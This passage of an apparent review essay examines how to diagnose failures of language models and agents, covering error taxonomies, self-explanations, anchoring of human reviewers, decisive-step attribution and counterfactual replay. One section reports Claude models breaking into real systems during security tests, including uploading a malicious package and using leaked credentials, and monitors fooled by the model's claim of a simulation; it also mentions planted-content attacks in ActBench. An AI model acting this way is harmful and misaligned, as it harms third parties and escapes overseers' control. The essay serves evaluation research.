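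A harder test would have the checker choose between the sorting model's first and second choices for each failure, shown in random order. For the equation, it might have to choose between Missing Required Element and Counting/Enumeration Error. Random guessing would still score 50%. A score near that level for a particular pair would mean that the boundary between the two categories is arbitrary, and the team should merge them or write a rule for choosing. A high score would show that the definitions separate similar failures, which developers need to know when they compare category counts.

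The checker also accepted 91.1% of the explanations for individual failures. It received the same information as the original judge, plus the judge's explanation, and assessed whether the explanation was correct. The 91.1% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the checker accepts bad explanations. If it accepts 95% of good explanations and 20% of bad ones, then about 95% of the explanations are good. If it instead accepts 80% of bad ones, only about 74% are good. Mixing in some explanations with deliberate mistakes would show how often the checker accepts bad ones.

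Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reworded the instructions for writing case labels, reran them, and compared the old and new labels for 100 failures by hand. In 45 cases the labels shared a concept, but one covered only part of the other. In 30 they differed in how specific they were, and in the other 25 they named different errors. If the checker would reject about 9% of the explanations under either wording, then at least 7 of the 100 failures (25 − 9 − 9) have two different explanations that would both pass. Some of these answers may contain two errors, as the equation answer did, but even then an explanation that passes the check may not describe the error that matters.

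The coverage figure of 95.2% is weaker than it looks. A model tried to assign each failure to a category in the library, and failures that ended up in "Other", "Hard to Analyze" or a category the researchers had set aside counted as uncovered. A library with the single category "Wrong answer" would cover 100% of failures, so high coverage needs to come with evidence that the categories are specific. The categories also came from the same failures, so low coverage would have been surprising.

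The best evidence for ErrorMap is that rebuilding its library produced many of the same categories, when it could have produced quite different ones. With a reworded prompt and a larger sample, 15 of the 17 categories had a counterpart in the new version. With a smaller sample and a smaller Qwen model as the builder, nine did, including most of the common ones. The researchers matched the categories by hand, which avoids relying on another model, but some of their matches are generous, and a stricter reader would have found less overlap. For example, they paired Counting/Enumeration Error with "Statistical or Probability Miscalculation", and Naming/Symbol Error with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error".

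### Can a model explain its own mistake?

Instead of using an outside judge, a team could ask the model that failed what went wrong. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested how useful such explanations are. Three people, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers by hand to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old's answer was formal and hedged, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders, where guessing would get a third right. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model to explain its choices.

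| Model | Correct matches | Stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

The accuracy and confidence figures are from sessions in which the models had no information about the source of the answers. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and most confident model, but it gave the most fluent explanation of its own errors. It described, for example, how it had taken enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of adolescence. Lee concludes that the model that described the bias best was also the most influenced by it.

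DeepSeek V4's diagnosis may well be true. It attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions, which fits a habit of reading formal prose as older. The results show only that a good explanation is no sign of good judgement. They don't show that good explanations go with poor judgement, because when DeepSeek V4 is excluded, the models that mentioned stereotypes most often were also the most accurate. Lee counted a word stem and did not have people rate the explanations, and the study used only three texts. It also had no control in which a model explained another model's choices. If DeepSeek V4 gave the same account of choices it had never made, the account could hardly be a report of its own reasoning.

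Model judges' explanations of their verdicts can also leave out what influenced them. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes tests in which a model chose the better of two texts with irrelevant labels attached. On a set of creative writing, swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% towards the text dated 2025, and Gemini's by 4%. The justifications seldom mentioned such cues.

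Some results favour self-reports. In separate sessions, Lee asked the models to divide 100% among the three possible writers of each answer. The three most accurate models gave the true writer between 48% and 61% on average, and the other three between 25% and 34%. Models that chose the right writer more often generally gave that writer a higher percentage, but the three most accurate models' percentages were too low. Claude Fable 5 put the true writer first 99% of the time but gave that writer only 59% on average. The percentages show only which answer a model favours, not why. They also depend on how the question is asked. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence was 88% when it had to choose one writer, but the published spread of its percentages implies an average of at most about 73% for its first choice.

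Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is easier to test. In one of the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, an agent had to create a shared folder. Its first command failed with the message "sudo: not found", meaning that sudo, a program for running commands as administrator, was missing. The agent wrote that it seemed to lack the necessary privileges. It then ran a command to create the folder, followed by a sudo command that would run only if the first succeeded. The same message appeared, so the first command must have succeeded and the folder must have existed by then. But the agent wrote that it lacked permission to create the folder, and built it somewhere else. A reader can check from the record that the agent's stated belief was false and that its next action was consistent with it. Showing that the belief caused the failure would require rerunning the task with the belief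 corrected.

### Inventing steps towards a known wrong answer

Anyone explaining a failure already knows the outcome the explanation must lead to. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model in this position. To get realistic mistakes for testing tutoring software, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a word problem and a pupil's wrong answer and asked for the pupil's reasoning. The model wrote 26,584 versions, about 12 for each of 2,220 wrong answers.

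In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3, and has 12 left. The package held 10 spoons, but the pupil's answer was 4. Claude Sonnet 4 set up the right equation, solved it and got 10. It then wrote that because Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, the package held 10 − 6 = 4. Nothing in the problem explains the 6, which is there only to reach the pupil's answer of 4.

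A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, gave 23.8% of the versions the lowest score for realism. It gave this score mainly to versions that solved the problem and then forced the wrong answer, or that contained incoherent steps. The real share of unrealistic versions may be higher, because some forced explanations passed. In one that the researchers kept, a driver needs to average 90 miles per hour for the rest of a journey. The explanation correctly calculates 90, then replaces it with 60 because the driver has already been travelling at 60. The prompt allowed Claude Sonnet 4 to reply that no plausible mistake led to the target answer, but the counts imply that it did so at most 56 times.

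Ikram and colleagues also tested whether the explanations led to the error, regardless of how convincing they sounded. They hid the final answer and had another model, a small version of Llama trained to continue pupils' mistakes, finish the reasoning. The judge had given 67.3% of the versions top marks for realism, but only 42.9% led the small model back to the wrong answer. Some of this gap comes from the small model's limitations, since it recovered the answer from only 70.2% of the pupil solutions in the original dataset. Even so, many explanations that sounded right did not contain enough to produce the error.

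Among the wrong answers with at least one explanation that passed all the filters, more than half had at least two explanations that described distinct mistakes. For a bracelet problem with the wrong answer 22, five explanations passed the filters. One was using the wrong kind of bead as the limit, and another was finding the right answer, 11, and then doubling it. A judge that writes one case label per failure would record only one of these possibilities.

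When ErrorMap analyses errors, its judge is given the failed model's written answer, which rules out many explanations of the error, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was given only the pupil's final number. The Sonnet results therefore apply most directly to benchmarks that record only a final answer, and to steps missing from the written working that a judge fills in.

### When people review a model's draft

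People can check every label a model drafts, but the draft may influence their judgement. In a study of coding agents, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels with supporting evidence. Two people then reviewed each failed run, checked the evidence and decided the final labels. They agreed closely on root causes, with a kappa of 0.83.

The two reviewers worked independently, but both started from the same draft. With nine causes in the published proportions, a kappa of 0.83 means they agreed on about 86% of the runs. Two reviewers who each left 93% of the drafts alone and changed the rest at random would also agree on about 86%. There is no reason to think the reviewers were that careless, but the kappa can't rule it out. Ruling it out would take a sample that people labelled without the draft, and Zhao and colleagues report no such comparison.

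Schroeder and colleagues measured the strength of this influence in an experiment with 410 annotators. When people labelled the quotations without help, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. When others saw the suggestions first, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. Agreement also rose, with all five annotators choosing only 8% of the suggested labels without help but 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance.

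Using the reviewed labels as the standard raised GPT-4's F1 from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4's labels had not changed. People working without suggestions found the theme of basing a vaccine decision on data in 4 quotations, while those with suggestions found it in 19. The reviewers felt more confident than the people who had worked alone, but they were no faster.

The draft probably influenced reviewers less in the study of coding agents. Schroeder and colleagues used crowdworkers and vague themes, on which several answers could be reasonable, while Zhao and colleagues' reviewers had a codebook and a complete record of commands. But some causes still require interpretation. If an agent relies on a command option that doesn't exist, Zhao and colleagues' categories would allow the error to be labelled a false premise, because the agent acted on an unverified assumption, or a knowledge gap,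 because it didn't know the tool. In such cases, the draft may determine which label the reviewers choose.

Their main conclusion could hold despite a fair amount of this mislabelling. They attribute 57.9% of the failures to misuse of available information and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or ability. False premises account for 30.7 percentage points of the first figure, and about two fifths of the failures labelled that way would have to be knowledge gaps instead for the two groups to be equal.

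*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Reviewers see the judge's suggestion but have to select a label from the full list, so they can't just press "approve". This makes them consider the alternatives, though they have still seen the model's suggestion.

### Tests that a category could fail

Blind labelling prevents a model's draft label from influencing people, because they commit to their own label before seeing it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this method in *RITE* on 100 runs by shopping agents. Three people judged whether each agent had solved its task, and the software locked their answers before showing them a judge model's verdict and reasons. The majority's blind verdict matched the judge's on 76 runs, with a kappa of 0.318. After the reveal, people marked "agree" with the judge in 252 of 300 individual responses, or 84%.

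The two percentages count different things, but counting individual answers gives a fairer comparison. All three people gave the same blind answer on 80 runs, so between 208 and 248 of the 300 individual blind answers matched the judge's. Seeing the judge's reasons therefore raised agreement by between 4 and 44 answers. Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, since the judge checked more strictly that every part of an answer had support, but only the blind figure shows what people would have concluded on their own.

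A team can also mix correct answers with the failures and hide from the judge which are which. If the judge finds a "first major error" in many of the correct answers, its explanations of the failures deserve less trust.

Held-out failures test whether a library of categories applies beyond the cases used to build it. A team would freeze the definitions and apply them to failures from new benchmarks, with "none of these" as a real option. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues partly did this when they used the ErrorAtlas categories to compare two Gemini models. They categorised all the models' failures on HELM Capabilities, most of which were probably not in the original 10% sample, and the checker preferred the assigned category 93% of the time. However, the benchmarks were not new, and the checker again had only to make the easy choice between the assigned category and a random one.

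When researchers plant an error, they know the cause of the resulting failure, which they don't know for ordinary failures. Stringham and colleagues similarly used known groups of questions, but those groups show where a model fails, not why. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took recorded workflows from an e-commerce platform and changed one value that a tool had returned. For example, a user who mostly watches local football might appear in the data as a blockchain enthusiast. They prepared 167 sets of runs, each with three versions: one with the correct value, one with a plausible false value, and one with an obvious failure message. The false values cut the success rate of ten models to roughly half its level with correct values.

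Even then, the planted error doesn't explain every failure. One agent received a time window that was wrong by 140 seconds. It called the tool again, got the correct times, and used them for several steps. It then replaced them with a ten-minute window of its own and gave a wrong answer. A judge that blamed the planted value would have been wrong, but would have been scored as correct against an answer key listing only planted errors. The version with the correct value helps because it shows how often agents fail without the planted error. Planting also covers only the causes that researchers think of, and changing a tool's output is much easier than planting a misreading in a model's reasoning.

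A team can also use a category to predict a model's answers to new questions. Suppose a coat costs $200, with 25% off in a sale and 20% off for members. The correct price is $120. A model that takes both discounts from the original price would subtract $50 and then $40, and answer $110. If the jacket answer came from a random arithmetic slip, the model should usually get the coat right, and its occasional errors should vary. If the unclear wording caused it, the $110 answers should disappear once the question states that the second discount applies to the sale price. A team could write 50 such questions and record in advance which answers to expect under each label, although the label "reasoning error" would be compatible with any result.

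## Does a cause label name what made the model fail?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

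This incident would not have happened if the test environment had been isolated, if the model had stopped once the evidence pointed to real systems, or if the test had included the filters that Anthropic ships with released models but, as is standard, leaves out of such tests. The misconfiguration, the model's recklessness and the missing filters were therefore all root causes.

An analyst would have no correct way to divide the incident among its causes, because each factor accounts for the whole incident. A chart whose shares add up to 100% can't show that. As with the jacket answer, the cause an analyst names depends on what the analyst could change. Someone who runs the tests would name the network settings and someone who trains the model would name its behaviour, but only the model's behaviour would appear in a library of model weaknesses.

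Anthropic's diagnosis changed within two months. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence the models were shown. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The label "thought it was in a simulation" is therefore at best part of the explanation. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

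Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. A judge model can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Some training transcripts contained such reasoning, but it didn't become more common as training went on.

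### Naming one decisive step

Researchers who study agents often ask the narrower question of which step made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (May 2025) defines the *decisive step* as the earliest step in a failed run that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, and people designed the teams in the rest. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and the benchmark tests whether a judge model can identify both. The best early methods found the right step in 25.5% of the runs by algorithm-assembled teams and 8.8% of the runs by hand-designed ones.

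The definition concerns what would have happened after a correction, but the experts only read the records and did not correct the step and let the agents continue. The first error in a run is also not always the decisive one, since powerful agents may repair their own early mistakes, as *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) points out. This is also a weakness of ErrorMap's first-error rule.

*Who&When Pro*, published in July 2026, creates failures deliberately so that the researchers know the faulty step in advance. They replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, insert an error there and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the data, they keep the run only if it now fails, and label it with the responsible agent, the step and one of 18 kinds of error. This has produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, covering text, images and video.

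However, an inserted error may be easier to find than a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that in one of the benchmark's text systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error, so a judge could find the step by looking for the gap. A failure also does not prove that the inserted error caused it. As with the false values planted in *RITE*, researchers need repeated runs without the error to see how often the agent fails anyway.

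### High scores for always naming the last step

A judge's accuracy means little unless we know how accurate a rule that ignores the text would be. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested several such rules on failures from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer. The outcome depends on the final state of a database, so they could check by replay whether any step had made the goal unreachable, for example by changing the database so that the correct actions no longer produced the required result.

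Of 596 failures by a small Llama model, only 66 (11.1%) contained a single step that spoiled the run. In the rest, the agent left the task undone. In one run, for example, the agent looked up the customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without making the required change to a reservation. No single step spoiled this run, since the agent could have made the change at any point before the transfer.

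A benchmark that requires a decisive step for every run needs a convention for these cases. Naagarajan and Streif used the point at which the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Under that convention, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of failures, beating every method they tested there, including GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o tended to name an earlier step as the root cause, also a reasonable reading of the run. Another judge, Mistral Small, improved from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another once its prompt explained the convention. Much of its apparent failure to diagnose therefore came from applying a different definition of "decisive".

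By design, these sets contain many failures of omission, so the figures don't describe benchmarks in general. When Naagarajan and Streif scored only the failures with a verified decisive step, always naming the last step did little better than chance. The share of failures with such a step ranged from 0% for one model on airline tasks to 87% for GPT-4.1 on telecoms tasks.

Their remedy is to subtract the accuracy of the best fixed rule (always first, always middle or always last) from a judge's accuracy. Who&When holds up fairly well under this test:

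| Who&When runs | Best fixed rule | Best early result | Best later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-made teams | 16% (always first) | 25.5% | 52% |
| Hand-designed teams | 12% (always last) | 8.8% | 28% |

The later methods evidently get useful information from the runs. On the hand-designed teams, though, the best early result was worse than naming the last step without reading the run.

Even a judge that beats the fixed rules is only matching a label, and that label may be one choice among several. Naagarajan and Streif also looked at TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent runs in which annotators marked every error they found. They found more than one error in 81% of the runs, and the average was four.

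### Replaying a failure with one change

In *counterfactual replay*, researchers test a diagnosis by restoring a failed run to the state just before a chosen step, changing one thing, and letting the same agent continue. Success alone doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try with nothing changed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) also measures how often the agent succeeds without any change.

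Their failures come from a simulated back office of an online retailer, where an agent looks up orders, issues refunds and sends emails, and a program checks the final state exactly. A diagnosing model reads the whole failed run. It knows that the run failed but not why, and it has to choose one step and one replacement action. The software then repeats the recorded actions up to that step and verifies that every response from the environment matches the record. It carries out the replacement action, and the original agent finishes the task on its own, five times. As a control, the software also restarts the run five times from the same step with the agent's original action. The score is

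causal repair = *s*₁/*k* − *s*₀/*k*,

where *k* is the number of continuations, here five, *s*₁ is the number that succeed after the replacement action, and *s*₀ is the number that succeed after the original one.

In one 44-step failure, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds and sent an email at step 43, and the checker's only complaint was that the email was missing or incomplete. The 13 diagnosing models disagreed about the repair, and these are four of their answers:

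| Diagnosing model | Step | Replacement action | After replacement | After original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | Send a different email | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | Look up an order | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 points |

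Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund that had been correct, and the agent never recovered. In the control, which kept the original refund, the agent succeeded three times out of five, presumably because it wrote the email again and sometimes got it right. Without the control, a diagnosis that only restarted the run at step 42 would have appeared to repair 60% of the continuations. The control also has to start at the same step as the diagnosis, because the agent recovered by itself 60% of the time from step 42 but 20% of the time from step 43.

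Canale and Soulis tested the models on 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each. They kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and seldom escaped when restarted at an early step. Even so, restarting at a random step with nothing changed led to success 27.7% of the time. The best model, Grok 4.7, had a causal repair score of +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest, Claude Haiku 5.5, had +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and Haiku's score rose to +47.4 at the higher setting.

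Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Some failures combine several independent mistakes, so no single action can repair them. A benchmark with one label per failure would still mark one step as decisive in each.

Agreement with other readers was a poor guide to whether a repair would work. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often, choosing the step that most other models chose in 87% of the failures, but it ranked only eighth in causal repair. Repairs at the most popular step did work better, averaging +48.1 points compared with +30.5 at other steps. But a model can find the right step and choose the wrong action there, and a label that records only the step can't show this.

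Always choosing the last step also works less well here. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. They conclude that the shortcut fails under replay, which is true of the rule alone. But +28.1 is still more than half the original score, because the model could choose a useful action and many omissions can still be corrected at the end.

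I trust these scores more as averages than as diagnoses of particular failures. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures a second time, its average score hardly changed (+33.5 against +37.1). But it chose a different step in 26% of them, and its score on each failure moved by 21 points on average. All the failures also came from one simulated business, and 41 of the 62 came from one agent model.

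### Repairs that succeed by luck

Running the whole task again is the easiest way to repair a failure, but people can easily mistake a successful rerun for proof that they diagnosed the cause correctly. In *Repair or Resample*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these reruns achieve. They ran 200 web tasks on three multi-agent systems and collected the 536 failed runs in a dataset called SymFail. Their software, SymTrace, records every response from a model or a tool. It replays a run by feeding back the recorded responses up to a chosen step, then lets the agents continue live.

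Three annotators independently labelled each failure with one of four main symptoms, condensed from MAST's categories, and marked the earliest step at which someone could usefully intervene. The four symptoms were breaking a constraint, repeating actions without progress, continuing past an unresolved error, and acting against the agent's own plan. Agreement on the main symptom was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62. Kappa was 0.81 for the type of step, and all three annotators marked the same step in 74% of the runs. A fourth annotator then reviewed everything and chose a set of symptoms that differed from the first three annotators' combined labels in 21% of the runs.

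Luan and colleagues compared six ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Rerun with comments from a critic model | 3 | 3.73% |
| Rerun after the agents reflect on their failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Plain rerun | 3 | 6.90% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

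In the last method, SymTrace uses fixed rules and a judge model to look for the four symptoms. When it finds a sufficiently suspicious step, it restores the run to that point and adds an instruction suited to the symptom, such as to resolve an error before continuing. This repaired 20.15% of the failures in one attempt, while plain reruns repaired 6.90% in three, which is good evidence that the symptoms are informative. The targeted method also beat the random-step intervention, a rough equivalent of the control in ReplayRCA, by about 16 percentage points. But the two differ in both the step and the instruction, so the comparison can't show which helped.

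The low rate for plain reruns also means few of these failures were one-off chance events. Success was much less stable. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed. If one of these tasks failed and then succeeded after a change to the prompt, an analyst could easily credit the change.

An accepted answer doesn't prove that the fault is gone. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents failed because the pages they extracted did not contain the weather records. When they were rerun without feedback, the records were still missing, but this time the agents answered 30% and admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns. The answer was correct, so the benchmark counted the failure as repaired. The agents that reflected on their error or received a critic's comments reported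 that they couldn't determine the figure, and the benchmark counted them as still failing.

### Causes and things that accompany failure

Agent failures are usually explained by having a person or a model read finished transcripts and assign categories. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that such a reader cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They note that poor checking of results, one of MAST's categories, is frequent even in successful runs, so finding it in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure.

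The design of a benchmark can produce a pattern that looks like a weakness in the model. ActBench tests whether harmful content planted in the material an agent reads can lead it into unsafe actions. In 84.6% of its tasks, the attack arrived through a response from an online service. Such responses also carried 84.9% of the attacks that succeeded, while the others came through local files, stored memory or tool descriptions. Because the two shares are nearly equal, the second is not by itself evidence of a particular weakness for service responses. After adjustment for the type of risk and the method of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), so the data show no clear difference between service responses and the other routes.

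Researchers often define a cause by what correcting it would have done, then have a judge imagine the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite AgentLocate, which adopts the Who&When definition but states that its judge does not carry out the counterfactual. They want researchers to test by experiment any claim that something in an agent's history made it fail. The researcher saves the run in a state from which it can continue, changes only the part of the history blamed for the failure, and compares how the same agent continues with and without the change.

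The change might repair an earlier error, insert one, replace the history with neutral text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. In one experiment, researchers moved identical wrong claims between a model's own thoughts and messages from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. An annotator might have labelled the original answers "failed to notice the error", but nobody could have learned from those answers alone that the claim's apparent source was a factor.

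Editing the transcript is not always enough to undo an agent's error, because the error may also have changed the world. If an agent refunds the wrong order and a researcher deletes the refund from the transcript, the money is still gone. The agent then continues with a transcript that doesn't match the accounts, which would never occur naturally. To measure the full effect of the error, the researcher has to restart the run before the refund or restore both the transcript and the accounts.

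I find the main argument convincing about causal claims. Reading can rule out some causes, since an agent that never issued a refund can't have failed by issuing the wrong one. But it can't establish that an event that did occur caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't yet applied their standard to real agent failures, so we don't know how often it would overturn existing labels.

### What replay can't settle

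Replay takes a lot of computing power. Scoring one diagnosis in ReplayRCA takes ten continuations, each of which can run to dozens of steps, whereas a judge can label a transcript in one call. Canale and Soulis used small models as agents and estimate that frontier models would need ten to a hundred times as much computing power. Many real failures also happen in settings that no one can restore to their earlier state, such as a live website or a customer's inbox. Pakhomov and Nijkamp allow for these limits and would accept a method of diagnosis that needs less computing power if its developers had validated it on a representative set of failures with causes confirmed by experiment.

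A restored run may also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random. Every restored copy matched its saved state exactly, and five copies of the same state always behaved alike. Yet the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the random number generator's position, and saving it as well removed every difference.

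SymTrace can't control what happens after the intervention. In one original run, Wikipedia returned the requested page, but in the replay it rejected the request because there had been too many. The final result never changed in these tests, in which a fixed program retried each failed tool call and no language model took part. Nobody knows how much such differences would alter a real agent's behavior. ReplayRCA avoids this problem because its environment contains no randomness.

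A successful repair may not reveal the original cause, even when the replay is exact. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would repair the run, and so would correcting the refund. Both repairs get credit, but only the skipped policy explains why the agent chose the wrong amount. Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction works, which here is step 5. A team that wanted a safety check just before each payment would care more about step 40.

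Similarly, if someone corrected the member's discount in the jacket answer, the model would presumably reach the right price whether it had misread the question or miscalculated, so the correction would show which line was wrong but not what caused the mistake.

Descriptive labels are still useful if people present them as descriptions. Luan and colleagues say that symptoms like those in SymFail can guide a repair without identifying a unique root cause. A team could, for example, report that 30% of its failed runs contained an unresolved error. To learn whether those errors caused the failures, it would need to test separately how many of those runs succeed when the agent has to resolve the error.

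### Adding and removing a suspected cause in single answers

When a model gives a single answer, with no tools or database to restore, researchers can still test a suspected cause by changing the question. Yang (2026) does this in *TRUE*. A language model sorts similar questions into groups, compares the wrong answers in each group with reference solutions, and proposes *failure modes*, conditions that make a wrong answer more likely. Yang keeps five for each group. The next step adds these conditions to questions the tested model had solved and removes or simplifies them in questions it had failed, with a new reference answer wherever the change requires one.

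If removing a condition makes the model succeed and adding it makes the model fail, the condition probably contributes to the failures. But conditions can interact. Suppose a model answers discount questions with these invented accuracies:

| | Convenient prices | Awkward prices |
|---|---|---|
| Question states what each discount applies to | 90% | 80% |
| Question leaves this out | 50% | 30% |

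Leaving out what the discount applies to costs 40 points when the prices are convenient and 50 when they are awkward. Awkward prices cost 10 points or 20, depending on the wording. Yang resolves this with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it. It averages a condition's effect over every order in which someone could add the conditions:

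φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of conditions, *S* is a set of conditions already present, *v*(*S*) is the model's accuracy with that set, and the sum covers every set that leaves out condition *i*. In the example, the average effect is 45 points for the missing detail and 15 for the awkward prices. Together they account for the full 60-point drop, from 90% to 30%. By the formula, harmful conditions should have negative values, but Yang reports positive ones, which presumably give the size of the drop. Yang stops at five conditions because each extra one doubles the number of combinations.

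The largest value, 0.37, was for "area calculation" in a group of basic algebra questions from the MATH benchmark. In a group of logic puzzles, the largest value was 0.25, for "overlooking constraints", and in questions about loops in code it was 0.27, for "unconditional update".

Yang repeated the whole procedure on smaller samples of 5 to 40 questions. The lists of failure modes were fairly stable, with an average overlap (Jaccard index) between 0.59 and 1.00. For two lists of five entries, an overlap of 0.67 means that four entries matched. The order of importance was much less stable, with rank correlations from 0.00 to 0.71, and between 0.33 and 0.44 even with 40 questions. Yang calls the method reliable for identifying failure modes in small samples. The overlaps partly support that claim, but the order is too unstable for a team to use in deciding what to fix first.

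A large Shapley value is also easier to interpret for some conditions than for others. "Leaves out what the discount applies to" is a feature an editor can add to or remove from a question without changing much else. "Overlooking constraints" describes the model's behavior, so an editor can only add constraints and see whether the model overlooks them. "Area calculation" is a topic. Adding it to a question the model had solved makes the question longer and harder, so a drop in accuracy may reflect the extra work and not a specific weakness with areas. Yang does not describe a control for this, such as an edit of similar length and difficulty that leaves out the suspected condition. That edit would serve the same purpose for questions as replaying the original action does for agents.

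## Does acting on a weakness library improve models?

Papers that use a weakness library to fix a model usually report that the model improved afterwards. The improvement alone doesn't show that the categories helped, because whoever made the fix had also seen the failures and often had extra computing power. A fair test would give two groups the same failures and the same budget of model calls, training examples or working hours, but sort the failures into named categories for only one group. The researchers would then score both groups' results on new questions. A third group, given the failures sorted at random, would show whether the content of the categories matters or whether working through failures in batches is enough.

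Zeng and colleagues' training experiment with EvalTree came close to testing whether acting on a weakness library improves models, but its categories were groups of questions, and the untargeted version had no access to the failures.

### Categories written as programs

Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, turn each category into a short Python function called a *prefix filter*. It reads a model's partial answer and reports whether it has already gone wrong or is likely to. Their system, PALLA, samples answers from a model and uses a checker, such as a compiler, to find the bad ones. It groups these by the checker's error message, and a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, writes filters for each group. PALLA keeps a filter if it catches bad answers without rejecting valid ones in the sample. When the model is in use, the software stops an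 answer as soon as a filter matches it, rules out that opening and starts again.

One set of 20 filters matches errors that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, makes when writing functions in MLIR, a language used inside compilers. The model often calls operations that don't exist. One filter, which matches 35.0% of the model's errors, searches for any line that stores the result of `torch.aten.softmax`, `torch.aten.log_softmax` or `torch.aten.logsumexp`. The three most active filters match 51.7% of the errors, and the full set matches 74.2%. Errors are less concentrated in the other four models, whose top three filters match between 22.0% and 40.0%.

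These categories are more useful than the AssertionErrors on HumanEval, because a developer who reads the softmax filter knows which names to correct. In one TypeScript test, the filters also raised the share of programs that compiled from 16.0% to 70.0%. A program can compile and still be wrong, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also solved 29 of 50 TypeScript problems within ten attempts, up from 16.

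However, the budgets were unequal because filtering raised the number of tokens (units of text) per answer by an average of 60.5% on MLIR, and by 914.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TypeScript. If the 16.0% was that model's starting rate, as seems likely, it would need about six attempts on average to write a program that compiles, assuming the problems were equally hard. Resampling until a program compiled would then have used fewer tokens than filtering. Filters make more sense where a team can't run the checker while the model is answering.

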